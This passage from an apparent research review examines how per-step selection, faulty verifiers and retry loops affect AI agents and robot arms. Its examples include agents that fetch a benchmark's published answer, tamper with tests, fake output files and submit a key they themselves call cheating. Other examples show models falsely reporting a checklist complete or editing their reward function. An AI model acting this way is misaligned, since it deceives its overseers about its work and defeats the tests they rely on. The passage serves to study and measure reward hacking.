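The theory behind the method comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let $\pi$ be the generator's policy. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the chance that the run eventually passes if the generator carries on alone from the record $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for that chance if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on alone. A perfect selector with every action available would choose

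$$\hat{\pi}(s)=\arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The policy improvement theorem, a textbook result, states that this policy is at least as good as the generator from every starting point:

$$V^{\hat{\pi}}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for all } s.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the generator's chance of passing is an average over the actions it might take. The best action is at least as good as that average, so an agent that takes it now and then lets the generator continue does at least as well as the generator alone. The theorem follows by repeating this reasoning at every later step, since choosing the best action there too can't lower the chance of passing.

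A real selector sees only a few candidates and sometimes chooses badly. Bhandari and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition based on the advantage of an action, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, which is how much better it is than what the generator would do on average. If $\pi_N$ is the policy that results from selecting among $N$ candidates, it is at least as good as the generator when

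$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_N},\ a\sim\pi_N}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

As before, $d^{\pi_N}$ covers only the records that the agent reaches with selection. The selector may thus pick poorly at some turns if it gains enough at others, and its judgement in situations the agent never reaches is irrelevant. The condition that this average is non-negative only restates that selection does no harm, because the total improvement equals the average multiplied by a positive constant. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular language model meets the condition, and the pass rates above suggest that these two selectors did.

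The theorem matters for strategy because a value such as $Q^{\pi}$ accounts for what happens after the next step, so a selector with access to it could assemble a plan that the generator rarely completes alone. Suppose a task can be solved only by a three-step version of the ten-step plan, with the same proposal rate of 0.05 and no carrier. The generator alone succeeds in about 1 in 8,000 runs, and a perfect selector with eight candidates at each step raises that to about 1 in 26.

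Such a selector needs very fine judgement, because at the first turn the right command has a value of $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, and every other command has a value of zero. A language model would hardly notice that difference by estimating each command's chance of success, so it would have to recognise the plan.

Even with perfect values, the selector can choose badly, because $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that the generator will finish the run without help. Suppose the example also offers a shortcut that ends the run at once with a 1% chance of passing. The selector would choose it over the first step of the plan, which has a value of only 0.25%. Yet if the selector kept choosing at the two remaining steps, the plan would succeed about 11% of the time. The theorem guarantees improvement over the generator, but not that the agent finds the best plan available to it.

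Some of the printed runs do look like plans that the generator seldom completes on its own. In the reverse-engineering task, where selection led K2-Horizon from a long analysis of machine code to a working program, all four runs without a selector failed. One of them had written a program in a temporary directory with only 19 pixels of its output wrong, but it then went back to probing the original and ran out of context four turns later. Another task was to write an interpreter that runs code written for a different type of processor. Without a selector, the agent first wrote the required file between turns 66 and 118, and one run in four passed. With DeepSeek selecting, it wrote a flawed first draft at turn 28 and passed at turn 137.

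In both tasks the selector mainly kept the agent from preparing indefinitely. In a run by Qwen3.6, it instead chose more investigation. The agent had to make an old software package work with a newer library, and one of the package's own tests still failed. All eight candidates treated the failure as unrelated, and five of them went back to rechecking things that already worked. DeepSeek, the selector, picked one that read the failing code, which fixed nothing by itself but was necessary for the repair. The run passed, while three of the four runs without a selector had submitted work that failed the package's tests. Bhandari and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that selection can rescue a sequence of steps, but not how often it does.

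### The selector sets the gain

Kang and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed the selector. Their main generator was TMAX-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work, which they ran three times on each of 98 tasks. Alone, it passed 50.00% of its runs. The pass rate rose to 68.03% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, chose among eight of its candidates, and to 51.02% when TMAX-9B chose among eight itself. Both selectors saw all eight candidates in one prompt. Because the generator and the number of candidates were the same, the 17-point difference between the two selectors comes from the quality of their choices and the effects of those choices on the rest of the run.

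More candidates did not make up for a weak selector. When TMAX-9B chose among its own candidates, doubling them from four to eight raised its pass rate only from 49.32% to 51.02%. A control that simply ran the first candidate the harness could parse had a pass rate of 49.66%. This fits the prediction that a selector with no preference for better candidates adds nothing, however many it has to choose from.

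Comparing candidates in pairs recovered some of the loss, bringing TMAX-9B to 54.76%, although the 95% interval for that gain (−0.7 to +10.2 points) includes zero. Another setup trained a separate copy of the model on about 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairwise judgements and used it only as the selector. This raised the rate to 57.14%, with an interval that excludes zero.

The trained selector was less reliable later in a run. On stored transcripts from other tasks, its top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% of the time in the first four turns and 54% of the time in turns 17 to 32. Agreement with a stronger model is only a rough measure of correctness. But a long plan also needs good choices late in the run, so this weakness would matter more for strategies than for short tasks.

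Per-step selection showed nothing like the enormous advantage over whole-run selection in these results that it had in the ten-step model. When TMAX-9B chose the best of three complete runs, it passed 55.10%, about the same as with pairwise selection at each step, and the two methods together reached 61.22%. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), choosing among five complete runs raised a much stronger agent from 83.1% to 86.5% on a version of Terminal-Bench. A task that an agent already passes half the time does not depend on a chain of ten rare commands that per-step selection could assemble. Average pass rates are therefore a poor test for rare plans, and a small average gain does not rule them out.

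### How far ahead the selectors look

Kang and colleagues' instructions to the selectors encouraged short-sighted choices. The researchers told selectors that compared candidates to prefer actions that change the state toward completion over those that "only produce more observations". They told selectors that scored candidates one at a time that an action that merely prepares for future work should normally get at most 5 out of 10.

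In one of their failed runs, the task's written rule conflicted with its worked example. At the fourth step, several candidates proposed investigating the conflict. The selector, a larger 27-billion-parameter TMAX model, instead chose a candidate that rewrote the program immediately, on the grounds that the diagnostic alternative was "purely observational". The rewrite relied on a wrong guess about the rule, and the finished program failed one of twelve tests, which was enough to fail the task.

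In an earlier study, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tested far-sightedness directly. They trained a model to estimate $Q^{\pi}$ from 80,000 runs labelled as solved or unsolved, then used it to choose among four candidates at each step while an agent repaired software bugs. On 50 problems, the agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 32.4%.

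Zainullina and colleagues then varied the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much a distant success counts. With $\gamma=0.9$, a success 20 steps further away counts for only about 12% as much. As $\gamma$ approached 1, the success rate rose and the runs grew longer. In the transcripts, they found that a longer horizon helped the agent avoid skipping steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the repair. Like the early steps of a coherent strategy, those steps bring no immediate reward and are useful only for what follows. The runs grew longer partly because a heavy discount favours any quick finish, so the higher success rate is better evidence that far-sighted selection can keep preparatory steps that short-sighted selection would cut.

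In the shorter runs that Bhandari and colleagues report, the selectors favoured visible work over reading. They might have correctly identified when to stop preparing, or they might have a general bias against preparation that happened to suit these tasks. The higher pass rates suggest that the selectors chose well on average, but we can't tell from those rates how they would treat a plan whose first steps appear to accomplish nothing.

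### An audit for reward hacking

Policy improvement is measured by whatever counts as reward. If the reward is passing the benchmark's test program, copying a published answer has a very high value, and a perfect selector would choose it whenever the generator offered it. Bhandari and colleagues therefore checked whether their gains came from cheating.

A language model checked all 2,300 passing runs for reward hacking. It worked as an agent in a separate environment with the full transcript, the task files, the tests, the reference solution and the test program's output, and could search these and run commands before deciding. It counted a run as reward hacking if the agent in that run had tampered with the tests, copied the reference solution or fetched the answer from outside. It did not count ordinary internet use, such as installing packages or reading documentation.

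The judge flagged 4 of the 430 passing runs without a selector (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with a selector (0.7%). No arrangement differed significantly from its baseline. The number of flagged runs also did not grow with the number of candidates. Of the 13 flagged runs with a selector, nine used four candidates and four used eight.

Most of the flagged runs exploited something in the environment. In three, the agent restored a corrected file from the project's version history instead of writing its own fix for a security flaw. In three others, it made a program exit before reaching the code that crashed. Only four runs fetched an answer from outside, and two of those had no selector.

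Cheating is very unlikely to explain the higher pass rates, because 13 flagged runs are too few to account for them. The figures are much weaker evidence about whether selection changes the rate of cheating. If the runs are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the cheating rate with selection is from about a quarter of the baseline rate to a little over twice it. The real uncertainty is wider because several cases come from the same few tasks.

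The selectors' instructions also limit what the audit can show. The selectors were told to pick the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress", which is close to asking for honest work. A selector told only to maximise the test score might choose differently, but the experiments didn't include one.

Judging only passing runs misses failed attempts to cheat. *Tmax* (2026), which introduced the generator that Kang and colleagues used, describes two such attempts from runs without a selector. In one, the agent read a secret key directly from a cipher program it was supposed to break, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Both runs scored zero, so an audit like Bhandari and colleagues' would have skipped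 them. The second run is especially relevant to strategy because the agent took several steps to make the final state look right.

The judge may also have missed some reward hacking. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) warn in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and they plant shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect their use. In a test reported in *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw the task, the transcript and the outcome classified only 36.4% of cases correctly and missed 65% of the real hacks. Bhandari and colleagues gave their judge much more information, including the tests and the reference solution, so its error rate is probably lower, but they do not report one. Their judge was also a version of the DeepSeek model that served as one of the selectors. If that model tends to mistake certain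 shortcuts for progress, the judge may overlook the same shortcuts that the selector favours.

The low rate of cheating doesn't mean that opportunities were scarce. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models were told to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from Terminal-Bench and similar collections, and they found ways to cheat on 22% of them. Models sometimes cheat far more often even without such an instruction. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, agents took them in 57.1% of runs on average. A rate below 1% therefore describes the tasks, models and instructions that produced it, and would be a poor guess for others.

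### The run that fetched the answer

In one of the 13 flagged runs with a selector, the task, mteb-retrieve, was somewhat unclear about the expected answer. At turn 21 the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's GitHub repository, explaining that the task's source code probably defined that answer. Over the following turns it kept choosing commands that downloaded the repository and read the published solution, and the run passed.

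This shortcut was a deviation, since the task-giver wanted the agent to work out the answer. It took several steps, and the selector favoured each one. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector that rates commands only by progress can favour such a shortcut when the task is ambiguous.

The run appears to pass the first of the two tests of a coherent strategy. Reaching the repository did nothing for the task by itself, and downloading it was useful only if the agent went on to read the solution. The selector already referred to that payoff in the reason it gave at turn 21. But that reason is weak evidence of how the selector decided, because the required output format puts the choice before the explanation.

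An explanation that requires less foresight also fits. Looking for the definition of an unclear answer is sensible at turn 21. Once the agent has found the repository, the obvious next steps are to download it and then open the file with the solution. A selector that judges only immediate progress could approve each of these commands in turn. The early steps would still be useful only because they lead to the later ones, but neither the generator nor the selector would need to have planned the whole route.

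The second test is whether the agent finds another way when something blocks the first, and the published account mentions no obstacle. An experimenter could create one by cutting off access to the repository just after turn 21. If the agent then looked for a copy elsewhere, it would show some persistence in seeking the published answer. If it returned to the task and worked out an answer from the files it had, the download would look more like an opportunity it came across.

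A single run also can't show what the selector contributed, and Bhandari and colleagues do not print the candidates for these turns. The selector made a decisive choice if seven candidates were honest attempts at the task and one tried the repository, but it made no difference if all eight tried the repository. The runs without a selector help little because there are so few. Across all the arrangements, agents attempted this task 32 times with a selector and eight times without, and the audit flagged one of the 32 and none of the eight. If the true rate were one in 32 with or without a selector, eight runs would still contain no flagged case about 78% of the time.

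How much the record contributed is just as uncertain. After turn 21 the transcript contained a search for the published answer, and after the download the files were on the machine. Both would make it easier for the generator to propose the next step, with or without a selector. One could measure each contribution by continuing the run many times from the record at turn 20 and from the record at turn 22, using the selector in some continuations and random picks in others. If random picks from turn 22 reached the solution as often as the selector did, then the selector mattered at most for the first step, and the later steps came from the record and the generator's own habits.

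That experiment is difficult to run. Zainullina and colleagues point out that the isolated containers these agents work in cannot be reliably saved and restored partway through a run, and that replaying the same commands in a fresh container may not produce the same state. For a run of 20 commands, replaying them and discarding any copy whose state differs from the original might still be good enough.

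## Robot arms steered by a faulty verifier

Researchers also use per-step selection to steer robots, where a bad choice can make the arm hit an obstacle or a person's hand. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm and deliberately added errors to its selector, which they call a verifier. The generator, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. At each decision it proposes between 1 and 75 chunks (short series of commands), and the verifier picks one. The arm carries out five control steps of that chunk, and then the generator proposes new chunks. A run lasts at most 200 control steps, or 40 decisions.

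The 60 tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The arm has to grasp objects by a safe part, hand things to a simulated person, or move around obstacles and hands without touching them. *LIBERO-Safety* ends a run at the first violation of a safety constraint, but Khattar and colleagues also count choices made after a violation to see whether errors recur. They ran each task ten times for each combination of verifier and number of candidates.

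### What the verifier scores

The verifier runs each chunk in a physics simulator for five control steps and gives it two scores. The safety score $\hat S$ is 0 if the simulator predicts no violation and falls as low as $-1$ if it predicts several. The task score $\hat T$ measures progress towards the next unmet goal, such as moving the gripper towards an apple, grasping it, lifting it and carrying it to a plate. The verifier picks the chunk with the highest total:

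$$\hat R = 0.5\,\hat S + 0.5\,\hat T.$$

Khattar and colleagues call this the predicted reward and built three faulty versions of the simulator behind it. One adds random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, which is how far the arm must carry an object to earn the full score for carrying. In the other two, the simulated arm responds too strongly or too weakly to commands. The errors affect only the scoring, since the run itself takes place in an accurate simulator. Rescoring the chosen chunk in the accurate simulator gives its clean reward, and a perfect verifier selects by clean reward.

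Even the perfect verifier predicts only five steps ahead. It can favour some preparation, but only because the scoring rule gives points for approaching and grasping. If the arm has to move away from an object to get around an obstacle, it loses points until it turns back.

### A small average gain and some large losses

Averaged over all 60 tasks, selection with a faulty verifier helped slightly more than it hurt. The share of runs that finished the task without a violation rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, a gain small enough to be due to chance. With a perfect verifier, it rose to 49.8%. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

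| Tasks | Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Perfect | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% | 600 |
| All 60 | Faulty (three types pooled) | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% | 600 per type |
| Human interaction, hardest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
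| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana | Arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |

Khattar and colleagues chose the last four rows after seeing the results because they show the effect, so these rows are examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does. The samples are also small, and the fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six runs. With 18 repetitions per task, safe completion in that group still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the drop in the obstacle group was weaker. Some other curves fell and then recovered. The curve for the same human-interaction tasks with position noise, for example, went from 56% to 48% and back to 56%.

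In the two groups where the arm responds too strongly, the predicted reward also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so those losses are not simple cases of the score rising while behaviour got worse. A frying-pan placement task is a clearer example. With position noise, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the clean reward of the same choices fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never finished the task, whereas its success rate with a perfect verifier reached 100%.

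### Why more candidates can make a choice worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem in language models. They used one large scoring model as the "true" judge and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then let the small models choose the best of $n$ answers, with $n$ up to 60,000. The true score first rose and then fell, and it closely followed

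$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence formula used earlier for best-of-$n$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scoring model. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Beyond that point, extra candidates do more to find the scoring model's mistakes than to find better answers.

This is a form of the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Likewise, the top-scoring candidate out of 75 is more likely than the top one out of five to rank first because of a scoring error in its favour. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true score changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, $n$, grows. It may therefore only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and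 then rise.

The pattern also appears in the more recent *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), in which a scoring model chose among a small language model's answers to school maths problems. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512. The turning point depends partly on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the amount of optimisation a scorer can support, measured as divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train it. Doubling that amount would require squaring the number of comparisons.

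More candidates keep helping if the selector makes no errors. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that a robot model's action error falls by 59.3% when an ideal verifier picks the best of 10,000 samples. But all of these results concern a single choice from a fixed probability distribution, while a robot makes up to 40 choices, each in a scene partly shaped by the earlier ones.

### Unsafe choices that look safe

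A verifier can select an unsafe movement for two reasons. It may predict the violation but give the movement enough task points to outweigh the penalty, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. Or it may predict no violation, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice.

To count the unsafe choices that the verifier missed under position noise, the researchers used saved decisions with 75 candidates each, from the 40 tasks at the two easier levels. They removed every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the remaining candidate with the highest task score. With only the first five candidates, 95 decisions ended in a missed unsafe choice. With all 75, 161 did, probably a little over 1% of the decisions. The candidates came from the same saved scenes, so differences between runs can't explain the rise.

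Part of the increase may come from which decisions Khattar and colleagues counted. With five candidates, they left out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe. With 75, every decision had at least one that did, so none were left out. If those 268 scenes were unusually dangerous, including them would raise the count even if the verifier were no more likely to miss a violation in the other scenes.

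Misses also rose when the simulated arm responded wrongly, from 17 to 50 with the weak response and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A safety filter wouldn't have prevented them. If the winning movement has no predicted violation, it already has the highest task score among the movements that look safe, so the filter would select it too.

### The scene as the record

The robot experiment includes both selection and a lasting record, but the record is very different from a terminal agent's. The policy (the robotics term for the generator) samples actions based on its current observation and the instruction, without a transcript of its earlier movements or the verifier's choices. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes most such models as effectively "Markovian", meaning that they respond only to the present. A few newer systems add a memory, such as stored video frames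 selected from earlier in the run.

The effects of one selection therefore carry over to the next mainly through the physical scene. If the verifier picks a movement that brings the gripper close to a person's hand, all 75 of the next candidates start from there. A grasped object usually stays in the gripper, much as a correct wheel stays in place in the combination lock. The scene can also change what the policy proposes, because the policy responds to what the camera shows. Unlike a transcript, however, the scene can't carry a stated intention or a note about what to do next, so any strategy in this experiment has to build up through the positions and movements of the arm and the objects.

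According to *DiVeR* (2026), candidate movements differ most at a few critical moments, when the choice between them also has more effect on the outcome. Selection may therefore have only a few chances to change the course of a 40-decision run.

### Do the errors build on one another?

Khattar and colleagues found that, for all three types of error, runs with at least two missed unsafe choices became more common as the number of candidates grew. This could mean that one mistake leads to the next, or that the verifier keeps making the same mistake. An arm that leans against an obstacle for 15 control steps can produce three missed choices from one contact. If the simulated arm always responds too strongly, the verifier may keep erring in the same direction even if its errors don't depend on earlier ones.

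More misses would produce more runs with two or more of them, even if the misses were unrelated. With 17 misses scattered at random over 400 runs, the expected number of such runs is about 0.4, and with 50 misses it is about 3. A count well above the expected number would show that misses cluster, but they could cluster because some tasks are harder than others.

Khattar and colleagues counted the runs that contained repeated misses, but did not measure whether one miss makes another more likely. They note that repeated misses need not be separate contacts and may come after a violation has already happened. A direct test would copy a run twice just before its first miss. The faulty verifier would make that choice in the first copy, and the perfect verifier would make it in the second. The faulty verifier would then control both copies for the rest of the run. If the first copy produced more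 later misses than the second, the original mistake would have helped to cause them. This should be easier than the similar experiment on terminal agents, because a physics simulator can return to an exact earlier state.

The closest evidence comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026). At each step, the planner generates 256 movement plans around the one that a policy trained on demonstrations would follow. A scorer trained on preference labels rates each plan over the next 20 steps. The planner then averages the plans, weighting higher-scoring ones more heavily, carries out the first action and plans again. This approaches best-of-$n$ as the weight concentrates on the top plan.

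A scorer trained on 300 human comparisons matched 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. But a planner that used it and strongly favoured high scores failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, while the original policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. In recorded runs, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With a different scorer, trained on 500 computer-generated labels, the arm stopped in a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly but the training data had never covered.

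Bakshi and Bose also found that, in all but one of the settings where stronger selection did harm, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the places the planner reached than in those the original policy reached. Early choices therefore led to scenes where later choices were worse. In the ten-step model, the carrier made deviations more likely by changing what the generator proposed. Here the scene also makes the selector less accurate. This might not apply to the experiment by Khattar and colleagues, where the position noise is equally large in every scene.

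To see where a run gained or lost, Bakshi and Bose split the difference between its total reward $R$ and the original policy's reward $V_0(s_0)$ into contributions from each step:

$$R - V_0(s_0) = \sum_t \big[\Delta_t - c_t + \alpha_t + \eta_t\big].$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is what selection gains over the next 20 steps, $c_t$ is the loss from random variation in the plans, $\alpha_t$ is the effect of averaging them, and $\eta_t$ is the choice's effect on the rest of the run, which the 20-step view leaves out. On the drawer task, the selection gains added up to −373 points with the human labels and +632 with a perfect scorer. On a plate-sliding task, the gains were positive, but the run still did worse because of $\eta_t$. The selector was short-sighted, and its choices improved the next 20 steps while harming the run as a whole.

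Errors can accumulate without forming a coherent strategy. An arm may move into a corner that the verifier overrates because each small movement scores slightly higher than the alternatives. If someone pushed it out, it might well return for the same reason. A better test of strategy would put a barrier in the way, so that the arm had to make lower-scoring movements before it could reach the corner. The planner's 20-step forecast might find a way around a small barrier, but then the planning would come from the search.

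### Softer selection and other partial remedies

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. In soft best-of-$n$, the selector picks candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta \hat R_i/\sigma)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta \hat R_j/\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ adjusts for how widely the scores vary. At $\beta=0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. With 75 candidates and an arm that responds too weakly in the simulator, Khattar and colleagues raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% by setting $\beta$ to 16. With an arm that responds too strongly, $\beta=8$ raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. With position noise the gain was only about one point. They tried four values and no single one was best throughout, so the figures for the best value in each case are probably a little optimistic.

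Both of the larger gains brought safe completion above the 49.8% that the perfect verifier reached with ordinary best-of-$n$. This may be chance, or it may be that always taking the top score does harm even when the scores are accurate, because they cover only five steps.

Khattar and colleagues also changed the weights of the safety and task scores, adapting a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). Safe completion in the human-interaction group, which had dropped to 70%, reached 86% with 75 candidates. Across all the held-out tasks, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the strong response and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the weak one. With position noise, the fitted weight for safety was zero, presumably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to be worth using, and violations rose slightly.

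Yu and colleagues instead subtract points from answers that look unlike the generator's typical output, where the scoring model is more likely to be wrong. In their maths test, accuracy with 512 candidates rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. A robot's selector may need more, because earlier choices can take the arm into scenes where all the candidates are unfamiliar. Bakshi and Bose addressed that problem by collecting half of their 500 labels from runs the planner had steered. With strong selection, the average reward on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834, still below the 898 that the original policy earned without selection.

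## Agents that retry against a judge or a test suite

A coding agent that submits work to a test suite often learns why an attempt failed, because the harness adds the error messages to the transcript before the agent tries again. A robot arm starts each movement where the last one ended, but nothing in the scene shows why the verifier passed over the alternatives. When all the coding agent's attempts share one transcript, they form a single agent run that ends with the last submission.

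Candidates drawn in parallel all start from the same text $x$. In a retry loop, attempt $k$ depends on everything before it:

$$y_k \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, f_{k-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is an earlier attempt and $f_i$ is the feedback on it. Whereas per-step selection discards rejected candidates, a retry loop keeps them in the transcript, often with the reasons for their rejection. It therefore always has a lasting record. It has selection only in a weak form, when a test or a score threshold decides which attempt ends the loop, because the agent makes one attempt at a time and nothing compares it with alternatives.

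A record of failure can help honest work. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes training software agents to make a second attempt after a failed one. When that training left out the failed patch and the feedback, the agent recovered from 12.6% of failures instead of 19.0%. However, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models become more likely to repeat an action after seeing it fail, and attributes this to the exact wording of the failed action in the transcript.

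### Essays that pleased only their judge

In iterative self-refinement, one model writes a draft, a second (often the same model with different instructions) criticises and scores it, and the first revises it. This loop can produce reward hacking within a single transcript, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

In one of the first experiments, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the increased toxicity as a harmful side effect, whereas its own experiment looked for failure at the main goal.

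The researchers started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both author and judge for five rounds of editing, with a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version by the same rubric, and no one rated more than one version of the same essay. They also added an "offline" judge, which was the same model without the earlier dialogue.

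With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop were close to human ratings for the original essays but much higher for the edited ones. The human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both the judge's scores and the human ratings kept rising. The offline judge, which saw only the essays, stayed close to the human ratings, so the essays alone do not explain the in-loop judge's higher scores.

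Pan and colleagues varied how much of the dialogue the author and the judge saw. When both saw one earlier round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, but with 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4 showed less inflation than GPT-3.5, and the human ratings of its essays rose towards the end.

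Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge is also the same model and mostly agreed with the human raters. The shared dialogue must have affected the judging as well as the writing. The essay loop kept a record but didn't select between drafts, since each new draft replaced the old one whatever its score.

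### Reflection leads to a false report

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether retries could lead models to cheat in ways they almost never did at first. In one task, a user asked the model to confirm that every item on a checklist was done before an expensive training run. Some items assigned to the model were unfinished, and the model got a high reward only if it recorded the checklist as complete. After a low reward, the model saw its score, reflected on how to improve it, and tried again in the same context, which gave the loop a record. The loop ended at the first high reward, which is the weak form of selection.

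GPT-4o-mini never made the false report in 10,240 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. In other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%.

The additional attempts can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. If a model never cheats in 10,240 attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03%. Even ten independent attempts per run would produce a false report in fewer than 0.3% of runs, or one or two of the 512. McKee-Reid and colleagues found about ten such runs. The models also can't have been copying their own earlier successes, because the loop stopped at the first success. The most likely cause is the low reward together with the instruction to reflect on it.

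But the task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so the feedback always pushed the model away from the honest answer. The same loop might have improved the model's work on a task it could solve honestly. Neither of the two models tested with reflection rewrote its own reward function, which the most extreme task required for success.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from such loops. In two of three training runs, the resulting model occasionally edited its reward function even without a retry loop. Training on successful single attempts never had this result, although two of those three runs stopped early for lack of successful examples. The experiment suggests that if a model finds a hack by using the record of one run, and developers later train on that hack, the model can become disposed to use it.

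### More submissions on impossible coding tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of retries on coding agents more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. An agent could then pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated. They instructed agents to stop and report a flawed test instead of working around it.

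Some agents cheated by editing the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. On software repair tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The success rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Cheating increases far less than it would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten attempts would include at least one cheat 98% of the time. The attempts within a run must therefore be strongly correlated, with some models cheating on a task right away and others rarely cheating on it however often they try.

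The five-point rise is also hard to interpret. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so even those with a single submission could get feedback before submitting, which may hide part of the effect. But the measure counts only successful cheats, so part of the rise may come from agents using extra submissions to fix a cheat they had already tried.

When agents could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option may have reduced the pressure to keep submitting, or it may have made clear that giving up was acceptable.

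More recently, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used tasks from the same benchmark with newer models. In one experiment, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna saw six teammates' honest code, all of it marked as having failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Seeing honest work fail can therefore encourage cheating, even without an example of how to cheat. The experiment didn't test whether agents react the same way to their own failures.

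Repeated failure may also change the model's behaviour without giving it any new information about the test. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3.6-27B that tracks how badly a task is going. The researchers showed the model output from failing tests, followed by a sentence stating how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the tests had taken. The activity rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten, while changing the number of seconds had no comparable effect. The activity also rose before the model cheated on ImpossibleBench tasks.

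Such a signal could accompany cheating without causing it. Researchers can test for causation by steering, which means directly strengthening or weakening an internal pattern. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to The Decoder, strengthening the "desperate" representation made the model cheat more, and strengthening the "calm" representation made it cheat less.

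*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether desperation is the right description, since the steered model cheated in a composed tone. The pattern may instead represent a situation with no apparent legitimate solution. In either case, a count of failures could make a hack more likely even if the agent has learned nothing new about how to carry it out.

### Three explanations of a late hack

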